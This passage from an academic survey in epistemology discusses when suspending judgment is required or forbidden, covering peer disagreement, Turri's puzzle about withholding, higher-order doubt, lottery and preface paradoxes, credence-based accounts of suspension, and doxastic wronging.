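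Unlike the hypoxia warning, the copilot's answer also seems to be evidence about the fuel. Suppose that Anjali started out 50 percent confident that there was enough fuel, and that each pilot independently gets such sums right 95 percent of the time. If she treats both answers as testimony, hers favors enough fuel by odds of 19 to 1, and the copilot's favors the opposite by the same odds. They cancel out, leaving her at 50 percent. Philosophers who think she should stick to her answer will say that she is relying on the figures rather than on her own testimony, and that the figures entail that there is enough fuel whatever anyone says.

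The "equal weight" view requires peers who disagree to split the difference between their credences, while extreme "steadfast" views never require them to change their minds. Lord and Sylvan prefer a moderate position that follows from their account of higher-order evidence. Disagreement normally provides a reason to suspend judgment, but this reason isn't always strong enough to outweigh the evidence. If you can plainly see that something is so, another person's denial needn't make you give up your belief. Lord and Sylvan don't offer a formula for the cases in between, but their view allows the right response to disagreement to differ between an easy sum and a long calculation.

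Everett thinks there is one sense of "ought" in which peers who disagree ought to suspend judgment, and another in which they ought to keep their beliefs. In the first sense, they aim to believe what is most probable on all their evidence, including what their peers think. In the second, they rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes them less likely to be right. Following the first tends to help individuals in the short term, and following the second helps both individuals and groups in the long term. Anjali needs the first, while a scientist working on an unpopular theory might do better with the second. But if these are different senses of "ought", they don't amount to a conflict between two requirements of the same kind.

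Christensen told 3:16 AM that the case for revising one's view after a disagreement rests on doubts about one's reliability, not one's rationality. The distinction matters when the evidence is mixed. If Jackson is right, two investors who know the same facts about a startup might reasonably reach opposite conclusions, so the first step of Feldman's argument fails. But they can't both be right about whether the company will succeed, so each still has reason to wonder how reliable their judgment is. If the evidence permits their beliefs but doesn't require them, either investor can suspend judgment in response to the disagreement without violating any requirement to believe.

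## Cases in which suspension seems forbidden too

Anjali can suspend judgment in response to the hypoxia warning, and two investors can suspend judgment when they disagree about a startup. But in Turri's puzzle, the only evidence a person has seems to count against suspending judgment.

One hundred of the world's leading mathematicians spend hours trying to prove or disprove P, the proposition that a certain set of axioms entails a certain claim. You wait outside to poll them as they leave. You understand the question, but you aren't an expert and can't hear the discussion. Nothing of practical importance depends on the answer, and you want to believe P if and only if it is true. Each mathematician sincerely tells you that withholding judgment on P is not the thing to do, and says nothing more. This is all your evidence about P.

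Suppose the experts all say that withholding judgment about P is not the thing to do, and none of your evidence supports either P or its negation. Then you should neither believe nor disbelieve P, which leaves withholding. But if the experts had all said that believing was not the thing to do, you shouldn't have believed, and the same goes for disbelieving. It seems to follow that you shouldn't withhold either.

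Three common assumptions together imply that nobody could be in this position:

- **Triad.** A person who has considered a proposition has only three options, which are to believe it, disbelieve it or withhold judgment.
- **Optimism.** Any body of evidence justifies at least one of the three.
- **Restricted Evidentialism.** Evidence alone determines which attitude is epistemically proper, except in "Jamesian" situations. In these, the evidence doesn't clearly decide the question, there is little prospect of getting evidence that would, and the answer matters for how one is going to live.

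The exception is a concession to William James, and it doesn't apply here because nothing in your life depends on P. So if all three assumptions are true, your evidence justifies some attitude toward P and nothing else can count against that attitude. Either the verdict on the case is wrong, or one of the assumptions is false.

Rejecting Restricted Evidentialism doesn't seem to help. Philosophers who think practical stakes affect justification would have to find stakes in the case, and there are none. Turri also stipulates that you have no preference among the three attitudes and that each would serve your practical goals equally well.

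### Withdrawing from the question

Rejecting Triad is more tempting. Turri compares considering a proposition to approaching a balance scale. You can step onto the right platform (belief), the left platform (disbelief) or the center (withholding), and each choice commits you to that being a proper place to stand. But you can also back away from the scale, which Turri calls withdrawing from the proposition. Withdrawing returns you as nearly as possible to your position before you considered P, and it doesn't commit you to regarding any attitude as appropriate.

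Turri was at first drawn to this solution because the distinction matched his own experience of deliberating. He then thought of a variant in which the mathematicians say only that *remaining noncommittal* is not the thing to do. Withholding and withdrawing are both ways of remaining noncommittal, so this advice seems to count against both. You could follow it only by believing or disbelieving P. Since nothing favors one over the other, you would have to choose arbitrarily.

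The variant is meant to give a reason why having no attitude would also be a mistake, which Wagner requires of any argument for an impasse. Wagner thinks norms could in principle forbid having no attitude. Someone who considers the evidence and then forms no attitude has responded to it, unlike someone who has never thought about the question.

### Whether the advice counts against withholding

Comesaña (2013), in *On A Puzzle About Withholding*, argues that you should withhold, whatever the mathematicians say. Evidence justifies believing P by supporting P, and disbelieving P by supporting its negation. It justifies withholding on P if and only if it supports neither, so there is no proposition it has to support to justify withholding. The mathematicians' advice supports neither P nor its negation. It does justify you in believing that they don't withhold on P themselves, and that you don't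 know whether they believe or disbelieve it.

A calculation supports this. Suppose that P initially seems as likely as not, and that the experts advise against withholding if and only if they have settled the question. Let q be the probability that they settle it if P is true, and suppose that it is the same if P is false. Then

Pr(P | advice) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × q) = 0.5

This holds for any q above 0. With the cautious juror's values, believing P and disbelieving it each have an expected value of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, while suspending has a value of 0. The threshold rule therefore still requires suspension, as it does whenever error matters more than truth. It also requires suspension in the variant, where following the advice would mean guessing.

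The advice would be informative if the experts were better at proving things than at refuting them. If they had an 80 percent chance of settling the question when P is true, but only a 40 percent chance when it is false, their advice would raise the probability of P to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 percent, which is still below the juror's threshold of 90 percent. The case would also be different, since some of your evidence would support P.

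Turri could answer that the experts are telling you which attitude to take, while the calculation treats their advice only as a clue to what they have discovered. He lets us suppose that they are also trained in epistemology, so they speak with authority about attitudes as well as axioms. We normally follow expert advice to believe, disbelieve, withhold, not believe or not disbelieve. Turri thinks that if advice not to withhold is the one exception, we need an explanation.

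Suppose that you have modest evidence for rain and a reliable adviser tells you to withhold judgment. On Conee's view, the advice defeats your evidence for rain, and withholding is then justified because you have no good reason left to believe or disbelieve. Advice not to believe can work in the same way, but advice not to withhold can't, because withholding didn't depend on any supporting evidence that the advice could defeat.

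What the mathematicians know about you also matters. One might object that nobody could seriously give this advice to a person with no other evidence. Turri replies that the mathematicians don't know you have none. We may even suppose that they reasonably but falsely think your earlier evidence makes it hard to choose between believing and withholding. This explains how they could give the advice sincerely, but it also makes the advice less authoritative, since it is meant for someone in a different position. If you knew what they had assumed, you could discount their advice.

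In *Resolving Turri's Puzzle about Withholding*, Becker (2016) explains why the advice still seems correct. He distinguishes a "subjective" sense of "should", which concerns your own evidence, from a "collective" sense, which concerns your evidence combined with the experts'. You should neither believe nor disbelieve P in the subjective sense, but you shouldn't withhold in the collective sense, because the combined evidence settles whether P is true. Becker holds that only the subjective "should" determines what you are permitted to do, so you may withhold.

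This seems to describe ordinary advice well. A friend who has seen the answer to a puzzle might tell you not to be agnostic about it, without meaning that you are being unreasonable. But Turri could revise the case so that the mathematicians say withholding is wrong *given only what you have to go on*. Becker's distinction wouldn't help then, and we would need Comesaña's reply that the mathematicians are mistaken.

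### Doubting every available response

Alexander (2013), in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt*, regards Turri's puzzle as one instance of a problem that can arise without any experts. On his definition, a person has a higher-order doubt about something if she justifiably suspends judgment about which attitude toward it is justified. Imagine jurors who agree that the evidence doesn't show that the defendant is innocent, but disagree about whether it justifies believing that he is guilty or only withholding judgment. Both sides have strong arguments, and one conscientious juror can't tell which are better.

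Philosophers are especially prone to such doubts. Suppose you believe that free will is compatible with determinism, and you learn that an equally well-informed colleague disagrees. If you can't decide between the equal weight view and the steadfast view of disagreement, you ought to be unsure whether your belief is still justified.

Feldman's principle implies that a person with such a doubt shouldn't believe. Alexander extends it to all three attitudes:

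- One's attitude toward a proposition is justified only if one neither justifiably disbelieves nor justifiably suspends judgment about whether one is justified in having it.

This only forbids people from having attitudes they ought not to endorse. It doesn't require them to endorse every attitude they have, which would lead to an infinite regress.

Alexander applies the principle to two friends, Alfred and Simon, who have studied the arguments for skepticism about the external world. They agree that they shouldn't disbelieve that they have hands, but neither can tell whether he should believe it or suspend judgment. Alfred believes it anyway, while Simon suspends. Simon tells Alfred that he is being unreasonable by his own standards, since Alfred admits that he has no better reason to believe than to suspend. Alfred replies that Simon has admitted the same thing and so is no more reasonable.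 Alexander thinks they are both right. If so, neither of them can justifiably believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment.

Perhaps nobody could justifiably have such doubts. Some philosophers hold that whatever justifies an attitude must be accessible to the person who has it, as pain is. Alexander replies that people can have access to their evidence without seeing what it justifies. Holmes and Watson may know the same facts about a crime scene, but only Holmes recognizes that they implicate Moriarty.

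Inferential internalism is a stronger view, on which evidence justifies a belief only if the person is also justified in believing that the evidence supports it. The juror could then reason that she isn't justified in believing that the defendant is guilty, because she can't tell whether the evidence supports guilt. This would remove her doubt only if she accepts inferential internalism, and she might reasonably reject it or be unsure about it. An epistemological theory can't guarantee that everyone knows which attitudes are justified, because people can doubt the theory.

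Another reply is that withholding is justified by default. Alexander accepts that someone with no initial justification for belief or disbelief has an initial justification for withholding. But initial justification can be defeated, just as it can be wrong to keep a promise that we ought to keep by default. To rule out a dilemma, we would need the stronger claim that withholding is justified *all things considered* whenever belief and disbelief aren't. Alexander objects that this is equivalent to saying that one of the three attitudes is always justified, which is what he disputes.

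Conee can accept the stronger claim without begging the question, since it follows from his view that withholding has no support for doubts to defeat. He needn't say that Simon *is* justified in withholding, since Simon may have sufficient evidence that he has hands. If so, Simon ought to believe that he has hands unless his doubts defeat that evidence. Whether or not they do, one response remains open to him.

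### Having no attitude at all

Alexander advises Alfred and Simon to withdraw, which means having no attitude toward the proposition that they have hands. They can do this and keep their doubt, because the doubt is about whether they are justified in believing that proposition. To show that withdrawing is permissible, Alexander appeals to Mark Nelson's view that there are no positive epistemic duties, since nobody could believe everything their evidence supports. Alexander adds that nobody is obliged to withhold judgment on everything the evidence leaves open, such as whether a pedestrian waiting at the light prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

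This advice has two weaknesses. First, the ice cream example concerns a question that most people on the street have never considered, whereas Alfred and Simon have thought about their hands at length. Tucker can agree that people needn't take attitudes toward what they haven't considered and still deny that this applies to Simon. Second, withdrawing differs from withholding only if withholding requires more than considering a proposition and neither believing nor disbelieving it. On Conee's minimal conception, Simon would still be withholding after he withdrew, but on a richer conception, such as Friedman's, he might not be, because he could lose all interest in the question.

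Alexander thinks Simon is in a dilemma within inquiry even if he violates no duty by leaving it. He compares Simon to a chess player who will be checkmated whatever move he makes. The player can abandon the game, but he is still in a dilemma within it. This comparison shows that Simon's inquiry has failed, which is bad. But if he may withdraw, no norm requires him to take one of three prohibited attitudes, so his norms don't conflict in the way that Sophie's obligations do.

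### Two grounds for withholding

Alfred's answer to Simon depends on treating belief and withholding alike. Flowerree (2021), in *When in Doubt, Withhold*, denies that they are alike. Belief commits a person to a claim about the world, so it is justified only if many things go right. Withholding makes no such commitment, and it is the proper response if any of those things goes wrong.

Flowerree agrees with Comesaña that you should withhold in Turri's case, but doesn't think the same reply is enough for Simon's. If withholding is proper only when the evidence is too weak for belief or disbelief, Simon can't tell whether he should withhold, because he can't tell whether his evidence is too weak. The problem therefore arises even without Alexander's principle.

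Two examples show what is missing. In one, you know that half the balls in an urn are red and half are white, so your evidence makes it 50 percent likely that the next ball will be red. In the other, you have elaborate instructions for working out the color of the next ball. You know that they settle the matter, but after hours of calculation you still aren't confident of the answer. You should withhold judgment in both cases, but for different reasons:

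- **Propositional withholding** is the response to evidence that doesn't sufficiently support belief or disbelief, as with the evenly mixed urn.
- **Doxastic withholding** is the response of someone who can't appreciate what her evidence supports, as with the instructions.

Simon can withhold on the second ground. Flowerree would therefore limit Alexander's principle to belief and disbelief. "I can't tell whether my evidence supports this, so I believe it" is absurd, but "I can't tell whether my evidence supports this, so I withhold judgment" sounds sensible. Alfred's charge that Simon is equally unreasonable then fails.

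This is a convincing diagnosis of the argument between Alfred and Simon, but Flowerree's rules, taken literally, create a new conflict. Under one rule, a rational person believes something if and only if her evidence for it is strong enough. Under another, she withholds if she can't appreciate what her evidence warrants. Suppose that Watson has conclusive evidence that Moriarty is guilty but can't work out what it shows. He should believe that Moriarty is guilty under the first rule and withhold under the second.

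The obvious fix is to require belief only of people who can base it on their evidence. Flowerree seems to intend something like this, since the paper says that Holmes may be justified in believing something while Watson, with the same evidence, is justified in withholding. But then a person's own failings could excuse him from believing. Flowerree raises this worry about a similar proposal by Paul Silva and Declan Smithies, on which people with cognitive biases might be doing as they ought when they disregard evidence. The worry applies to this fix too, because if Gabriel's prejudice leaves him unable to appreciate what Dana tells him about his experiment, he seems to have a doxastic ground for withholding. We could exclude inabilities caused by prejudice, but Simion would ask why slowness excuses Watson if prejudice doesn't excuse Gabriel.

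### A belief that would make itself false

An older candidate for an impasse is the case of a runner who has good reason to believe that she will win a race. She also has good reason to believe that if she believes this, she will become overconfident and lose. Turri traces the example to a 1993 paper by Douglas Odegard.

Suppose someone has a 95 percent chance of winning if she doesn't believe she will win, but only a 20 percent chance if she does. If she believes she will win, her evidence indicates she will lose. If she suspends judgment or believes she will lose, her evidence indicates she will win. None of these three attitudes fits the evidence she has while holding it.

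Conee's 1994 argument that a thinker can always withhold judgment was a reply to this kind of example. It applies to the runner if she has no reason to accept or deny that she will win. The threshold rule also favors withholding if we compare what would happen under each attitude. With the cautious juror's values, the expected values are:

- believing that she will win: 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7
- disbelieving it: 0.05 − 0.95 × 9 = −8.5
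- suspending judgment: 0

But once she suspends, her chance of winning is 95 percent, above her threshold for belief. So it isn't obvious that she lacks a reason to accept that she will win.

*In defence of object-given reasons* (Vollmer 2024) suggests that when believing p affects whether p is true, we can treat the belief as answering the question "If I were to believe p, would p be the case?" For the runner, the answer is probably no. Her past victories are evidence that she will win if she stays uncommitted, but they don't support adopting the belief. This gives Conee the claim he needs. She may find it hard to stay neutral when she can work out that neutral runners like her usually win, but that difficulty is psychological, like Carl's when he can't stop thinking about his lost test.

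Turri accepts for the sake of argument that lacking other reasons gives a person a reason to withhold. He thinks his own example is different because the mathematicians' unanimous testimony seems to outweigh that reason, whereas nobody has advised the runner against withholding.

### When the reasons to suspend are defeated

If withholding does need a reason, as Turri's talk of outweighing suggests, a more general puzzle arises. Vollmer (2025), in *The puzzle of defeated suspension*, starts with the contrast between tied reasons for action, which permit either option, and tied evidence, which permits neither belief nor disbelief. Several philosophers explain this difference by appealing to reasons to suspend judgment. Vollmer asks what happens if something defeats those reasons.

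Suppose that two equally reliable informants contradict each other about whether a shop is open. A trustworthy epistemologist then mistakenly tells you that you lack sufficient reason to suspend judgment. This leads to one of two unattractive results. If belief and disbelief are still impermissible, you seem to have no permissible attitude left. If they were impermissible only because you had reason to suspend, you may now believe whichever informant you like.

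Vollmer's earlier paper shows how such a situation could arise. On its account, you weigh reasons on two scales. The first is for the question "Is p the case?", with belief on one side and disbelief on the other. The second is for the question "Am I in a position to tell whether p?", with suspension on one side and being decided on the other. Believing and disbelieving are both ways of being decided, so a reason to think you can't tell counts against both. In the shop case, the conflict between the informants gives you such a reason. Without that reason, only the tie on the first scale remains, and you seem as free to choose as someone facing Tucker's two life-saving buttons.

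Some explanations of balanced evidence leave no room for this problem, which may be a flaw. In *Explanations of the difference between prohibitive balancing and permissive balancing*, Xu criticizes John Brunero's explanation because it includes reasons for suspension but can't accommodate reasons against it.

The most common response to the puzzle is to look for reasons to suspend that remain undefeated. Respect for the truth is one candidate, since Tucker thinks it gives us a reason to suspend whatever our evidence. *Suspension of judgment, hinge style* bases another on a "hinge", something we take for granted when we judge. The hinge here is that we are fallible to some degree, and together with evidence about how fallible we are, it always gives us a reason to suspend. But a reason can always be present without always being strong enough. If expert testimony can outweigh a reason for belief,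 it is unclear why it could never outweigh these reasons to suspend.

Vollmer thinks that relying on undefeated reasons has significant downsides, and proposes that in extreme cases a form of higher-order suspension becomes rational. He treats this as an additional doxastic option alongside the usual three, and recommends the same treatment for higher-order doubt. In terms of his two scales, the natural reading is that you suspend judgment about whether you are in a position to tell. Simon, for instance, would neither accept nor deny that he can tell whether he has hands. Unlike someone who withdraws, he would still be engaged with the problem, but he wouldn't be committed to Alfred's answer or the skeptic's.

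The new option avoids the impasse only if it is permissible, and an expert could advise against it too. Vollmer could add suspension at a still higher level, but an expert could also advise against that. Conee does not need further levels, because on his conception a person is already withholding judgment about the shop if she neither believes nor disbelieves that it is open and is unsure whether she can tell.

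## Suspending on many propositions at once

In Turri's and Vollmer's cases, suspending judgment is a problem because mathematicians or an epistemologist advise against it. Wagner describes a case without such advice. A student, Sarah, has taken an online test with ten yes/no questions and badly wants a perfect score. She is confident of every answer, but the system reports that exactly one is wrong, without indicating which, and gives her one chance to revise. She has little time and no access to further information. She checks all ten answers carefully and can't find the mistake.

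If her evidence for each answer is equally good, each is 90 percent likely to be correct. The probability that all ten are correct is 0, so she ought to disbelieve that they are. It is less clear what she should think about each answer. One relevant principle is closure under conjunction, which Smith (2020) states in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*. Under this principle, someone who has justification for believing each of a set of propositions has justification for believing their conjunction, the claim that they are all true.

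Sarah has four main options. The last column gives the expected score of her attitudes toward the ten answers under the threshold rule, where a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −2 and suspension scores 0.

| Sarah's response | What is wrong with it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that each of the ten is correct | By closure, she could then believe that they are all correct, which she knows is false | 7 |
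| Believe nine and disbelieve one | She goes against her evidence for that answer, and treats it differently from nine others with equally good evidence | 4.6 |
| Believe nine and suspend on one | She disregards strong evidence for that answer, and again treats equal evidence unequally | 6.3 |
| Suspend on all ten | She disregards strong evidence for every answer | 0 |

Wagner thinks that suspending judgment on all ten answers is in some sense Sarah's best response. It is compatible with disbelieving that all ten are correct, and it treats equally supported answers alike. It also helps her give up a hopeless search and decide what to submit. But Wagner doesn't think it is epistemically rational, because Sarah has good evidence that each answer is correct. Having no attitude toward the answers would be no better. Wagner concludes that Sarah is in a genuine dilemma.

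If Sarah believes all ten answers, she will have nine true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 9 − 2 = 7 whichever answer is wrong. Suspending on all ten scores worst, so Wagner's preference for it must rest on consistency and equal treatment, not on accuracy.

Wagner points out that Sarah's practical problem, unlike her epistemic one, has a solution. She should resubmit the same answers, since changing one at random would lower her score nine times out of ten. This is right if each point matters to her. If only a perfect score is useful to her, she should change one at random, because the old answers are sure to fail. Either way, she can decide what to submit from the odds alone.

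### Longer tests

Wagner's objection to suspending assumes that Sarah ought to believe what is 90 percent likely. At the cautious juror's threshold of exactly 0.9, she may either believe or suspend judgment on each answer. At a threshold of 0.95, she ought to suspend on all ten. She can still disbelieve that they are all correct without breaking any rule, just as someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can suspend on heads, suspend on tails, and disbelieve that it landed both ways.

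The clash returns if the test is longer. With 100 answers and exactly one mistake, each answer is 99 percent likely to be correct, which is above the threshold of 0.95. In general, if exactly one of n answers is wrong, each has a probability of 1 − 1/n of being correct, which is greater than a threshold t whenever n is greater than 1/(1 − t). The clash therefore occurs on any test with more than 20 questions if the threshold is 0.95, and more than 1,000 if it is 0.999. No threshold below 1 avoids the clash for every length of test.

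Sarah could raise her threshold to suit each test. But then whether she may believe her answer to the third question would depend on how many other questions the test has, which seems irrelevant.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Sarah's case combines features of two older paradoxes. Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. If a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 percent likely to lose, so it seems justified to believe of each that it will lose. By closure, it would be justified to believe that all of them will lose, even though one is sure to win. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. She also knows how often careful authors make mistakes, so she believes that the book contains at least one error.

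Defenders of closure can treat the two paradoxes differently. They can deny that anyone is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose, and say that the author should believe only that her book *probably* contains an error. Neither response clearly works for Sarah, because her evidence for each answer includes the reasoning that led her to it, not just the odds, and the system has told her that there is definitely a mistake. Smith discusses a recent paradox from Marvin Backes and Francesco Praolini that also draws on both the lottery and the preface to block the familiar ways of saving closure. In *A bitter pill for closure*, Backes argues that this paradox makes a much stronger case against closure than the older ones do.

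One reply is to give up closure. Each belief carries a small risk of error, and the risks add up, so a person can have enough evidence for each of ten claims and far too little for their conjunction. Sarah could then believe that each answer is correct and also that one of them is wrong. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, lists explaining such combinations among the usual motivations for introducing credences. Giving up closure doesn't permit believing both a claim and its negation, because the two can't both be more than 50 percent likely.

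The apparent drawback of rejecting closure is that people could no longer rely on a long argument just because they believed every premise. Suppose a detective's case against the gardener requires ten independent claims to be true, each 95 percent likely. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Closure would let her believe the whole case because she is justified in believing each part, but it seems better for her to notice how weak the whole case is.

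Closure also has odd results when applied to knowledge. *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* (2023) considers someone who knows many claims in a set and then learns that exactly one of the claims in the set is false. Suppose Sarah knew her first nine answers, got the tenth wrong, and is then told that exactly one of the ten is wrong. If she still knows the first nine, closure allows her to combine them and deduce that the tenth is the mistake, although she was given no clue about which answer it was. If she can't deduce this, she must have lost some of her knowledge when she was told of the mistake.

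Alternatively, we could keep closure and require suspension wherever a person has only statistical evidence. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith takes this view of beliefs that a ticket has lost based only on the odds. He thinks several independent arguments support it, so the lottery paradox gives us no reason to abandon closure. Del Rio, like Dorst, thinks the odds can be enough to justify belief.

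Even if Smith is right about lotteries, Sarah has more than statistical evidence. Smith defends closure against the newer paradox with a "normic" theory of justification. Roughly, the theory says that evidence justifies a belief only if, given that evidence, the belief's being false would be abnormal and so require a special explanation. A ticket's winning requires no such explanation, since some ticket had to win. Perhaps the same is now true of Sarah's mistake. Before the report, an error in any answer would have been surprising. Now that she knows there is one, finding it in the third answer would be no more surprising than finding it in any other. If so, she has lost her justification for all ten beliefs and can suspend on all of them without fault.

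But this makes justification very easy to lose. If Sarah had answered 10,000 questions, all on equally good evidence, and then learned that she had made one mistake, she would have to suspend judgment on every answer, including the 9,999 she had got right for good reasons.

Wagner instead accepts the dilemma. This is reasonable only if we are more confident in closure and in the requirement to believe what is 90 percent likely than we are that a person can always comply with epistemic norms. Both principles are open to doubt. If a 90 percent likelihood permits belief but doesn't require it, Sarah may suspend on all ten answers. If closure fails for long conjunctions, she can believe each answer while admitting that one is wrong. Rejecting closure seems the better solution because it works for tests of any length and doesn't require her to disregard any evidence.

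### Having no evidence at all

In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013), Friedman applies similar arithmetic to people who, unlike Sarah, have no relevant evidence, and uses it to argue against the view that suspending judgment is just having a middling credence. Her argument relies on an "absence of evidence norm", which permits people to suspend judgment about an ordinary contingent proposition (roughly, one that could be true or false) if they have no evidence for or against it.

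In Friedman's example, someone will collect snowflakes from different parts of the world, and you have to decide whether each one matches a certain shape. You know what snowflakes are, but have no idea what shapes they come in or how common each shape is. You seem entitled to suspend judgment about whether the first snowflake will match, whether the second will, and so on, and also about whether they will *all* match.

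Suppose that a credence is middling if it is between 0.1 and 0.9. You have a credence of 0.5 that any given snowflake will match, and you treat the snowflakes as independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change your credence about another. Then your credences in the conjunctions are:

- three snowflakes all match: 0.5³ = 0.125
- four snowflakes all match: 0.5⁴ = 0.0625

The credence for three is still middling, but the credence for four is low enough for disbelief. You should also be 93.75 percent confident (1 − 0.0625) that at least one of the four will match, which is high enough for belief. If the limit for disbelief is lowered to 0.01, the same problem arises with seven snowflakes.

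The absence of evidence norm permits you to suspend but doesn't require it, so you could follow the threshold rule by believing that at least one of the four snowflakes will match. But del Rio (2022) reports in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* that Friedman also appeals to a stronger norm, which forbids believing ordinary contingent propositions a priori, that is, without relying on experience. If your belief that at least one snowflake will match counts as a priori, the stronger norm forbids a belief that the threshold rule requires.

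The argument's weakest point is its assumption of independence. You would have to know a lot about snowflakes to be sure that they match independently, each with a probability of 0.5. If you knew that four coins were fair, you would have good reason to disbelieve that they would all land heads. But if you know nothing about snowflake shapes and the first three match, you should presumably become more confident that the fourth will too. For example, if you initially consider every possible proportion of matching snowflakes equally likely, the probability that n snowflakes will all match is 1/(n + 1). This is 0.2 for four snowflakes and doesn't fall below 0.1 until there are ten.

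Friedman could instead use propositions about unrelated subjects, so that learning about one would give you no evidence about the others. But then it is less obvious that you may suspend on the conjunction, because if you had no idea about four unrelated matters, it would be reasonable to doubt that all four claims were true.

If Friedman's argument succeeds, a defender of exact credences can escape it only by counting every credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspension. Belief would then require a credence of 1, the same threshold Sarah would need to be safe on every test. Del Rio points out that nobody could then be more confident of one belief than another, or become surer of something she already believed. Conditionalization also never lowers a credence of 1, so a person who followed it could never rationally give up a belief.

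Daniel Greco defends the view that belief is credence 1 by letting what a person is certain of depend on context. He says he is normally certain of the time on his computer screen, but not if someone asks him to bet his life on it to win a penny. Del Rio replies that he would refuse the bet and still believe it was 5:26.

Friedman argues that even this account makes suspension too narrow. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths, and nobody can give all of them a credence above 0 without the total exceeding 1. So a person must have a credence of 0 in some of them, even though she has no evidence about the table and seems entitled to suspend judgment. Del Rio replies that there are two ways of lacking evidence. A person might have a mysterious ticket that may not even be for a lottery, or she might know that her ticket is one of uncountably many in a lottery with a single winner.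 Someone with a credence of 0 in a particular length is like the person in the second case, and it is far from clear that this person may suspend judgment.

### Ranges of confidence

Perhaps someone who knows nothing about snowflakes shouldn't have an exact credence about them. On the usual account of imprecise credences, a set of credence functions represents her state of mind, and her confidence covers the range of values those functions assign. If her confidence in each match ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and every function treats the snowflakes as independent, then her confidence that four will all match ranges from 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 to 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. Some of these values are above 0.1, so her state as a whole doesn't amount to disbelief, and we can count it as suspension.

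But the highest value for a conjunction about eleven snowflakes is 0.8¹¹, or about 0.086, which is low enough for disbelief on every function. Del Rio argues that ranges that stop short of both 0 and 1 can't allow suspension on conjunctions and disjunctions of every length. Someone with no evidence might therefore have the full range from 0 to 1.

Ranges this wide make it hard to explain comparisons of confidence. Del Rio describes an urn that you know contains at least one marble and only red or blue marbles, but you know nothing else about it. You may suspend judgment about whether all the marbles are blue and about whether some are. If your range is 0 to 1 for both, it is unclear how you can be more confident that some are blue than that all are. One answer is to compare the two claims within each function. Every function makes it at least as likely that some are blue as that all are,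 and many make it more likely.

This answer doesn't help when the claims are unrelated. You believe that the book on your desk will still be there in a second, with a credence of, say, 0.999. Your range of credences that some of the marbles are blue includes 0.9999. So you don't count as more confident about the book than about the marbles, though you obviously are. Del Rio leaves open whether a more refined rule for comparing confidence could solve this.

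Having a wide range of confidence also can't be the only way to suspend judgment. Scott Sturgeon treats suspension as having a sufficiently wide range. According to Friedman's *Committed Neutrality in the Rational Mind* (2022), Sturgeon's proposal implies that a range from l to u amounts to suspension only if its width, u − l, is greater than both l and 1 − u. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 is too narrow, because its width of 0.2 is less than 0.4. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads has no range at all, so she wouldn't be suspending judgment. Friedman reasonably objects that the proposal leaves out too many cases of suspension.

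The account that Brössel and Eder propose, on which a person gives weights to several ways of reasoning, can explain both suspension and comparisons of confidence without using ranges. Suppose that there are four marbles in the urn, and that you give equal weight to three strategies. One assumes that all the marbles are blue, another that they are all red, and another that each independently has a 0.5 chance of being blue. Your overall credences are then:

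- all four are blue: (1 + 0 + 0.0625)/3 ≈ 0.35
- a particular marble is blue: (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5
- at least one is blue: (1 + 0 + 0.9375)/3 ≈ 0.65

You suspend on all three claims, in the "weak" sense of suspending, because your strategies conflict. You are also more confident of the third claim than of the first, and more confident about the book than about either. Your credence that all the marbles are blue never falls below 1/3, however many marbles there are.

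But these overall credences are all middling, so the simple view that Friedman attacks leads to the same verdict. They are middling because you don't treat the marbles as independent overall, since seeing a blue one would make you expect more blue ones. If every strategy you trusted gave each marble an independent 0.5 chance of being blue, you would disbelieve that all four were blue, and it is hard to see why that would be a mistake.

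## Moral reasons to withhold belief

People, unlike marbles in an urn, often mind when others draw conclusions about them from the other members of their group. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, DC. He had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its attendants were black. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, describes how a woman handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He patiently told her to try one of the attendants, who were all in uniform.

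Suppose the make-up of the club made it 95 percent likely that a black man in the lobby was an attendant. The cautious juror's threshold for belief is 90 percent, so by that standard the woman ought to have believed that Franklin was an attendant. But the belief seems to wrong him even apart from her order to fetch her coat. If it does, she owed it to him to withhold belief.

### Wronging someone by believing something

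In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that one person can wrong another by what she believes about him. In their main example, you have been sober for eight months after a long struggle with alcohol. At a reception you resist the temptation to drink, but someone spills wine on your sleeve. Your spouse smells it when you get home, and you can see from her eyes that she thinks you have started drinking again.

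Basu and Schroeder base their argument on what would count as an adequate apology. If your spouse apologized for not looking into the matter more carefully, or for letting her suspicion show, but went on believing that you had been drinking, you would still feel that she owed you a further apology. They conclude that the belief itself wrongs you, apart from its causes and effects.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, see the appeal of such examples but think the wrong always lies in something closely connected to the belief, such as failing to hear you out. Others doubt that people have enough control over their beliefs to wrong anyone by them. Basu and Schroeder reply with the case of Neil, who has no interest in Taylor Swift but suddenly hears a lot of evidence that she has a dog also named Taylor Swift. It would be odd to say that he has to believe it.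 The case shows that indifference can keep a person from forming a belief, but it is less clear that moral concern can do the same for someone who wants her coat.

If Basu and Schroeder are right about the club, morality forbids the woman to believe that Franklin is an attendant. Her statistics hardly allow her to believe that he isn't one. So as long as she is considering the question, she ought morally to suspend judgment. Whether this clashes with an epistemic requirement depends on how much evidence she needs for belief, and on whether statistics are the right kind.

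### Raising the amount of evidence required

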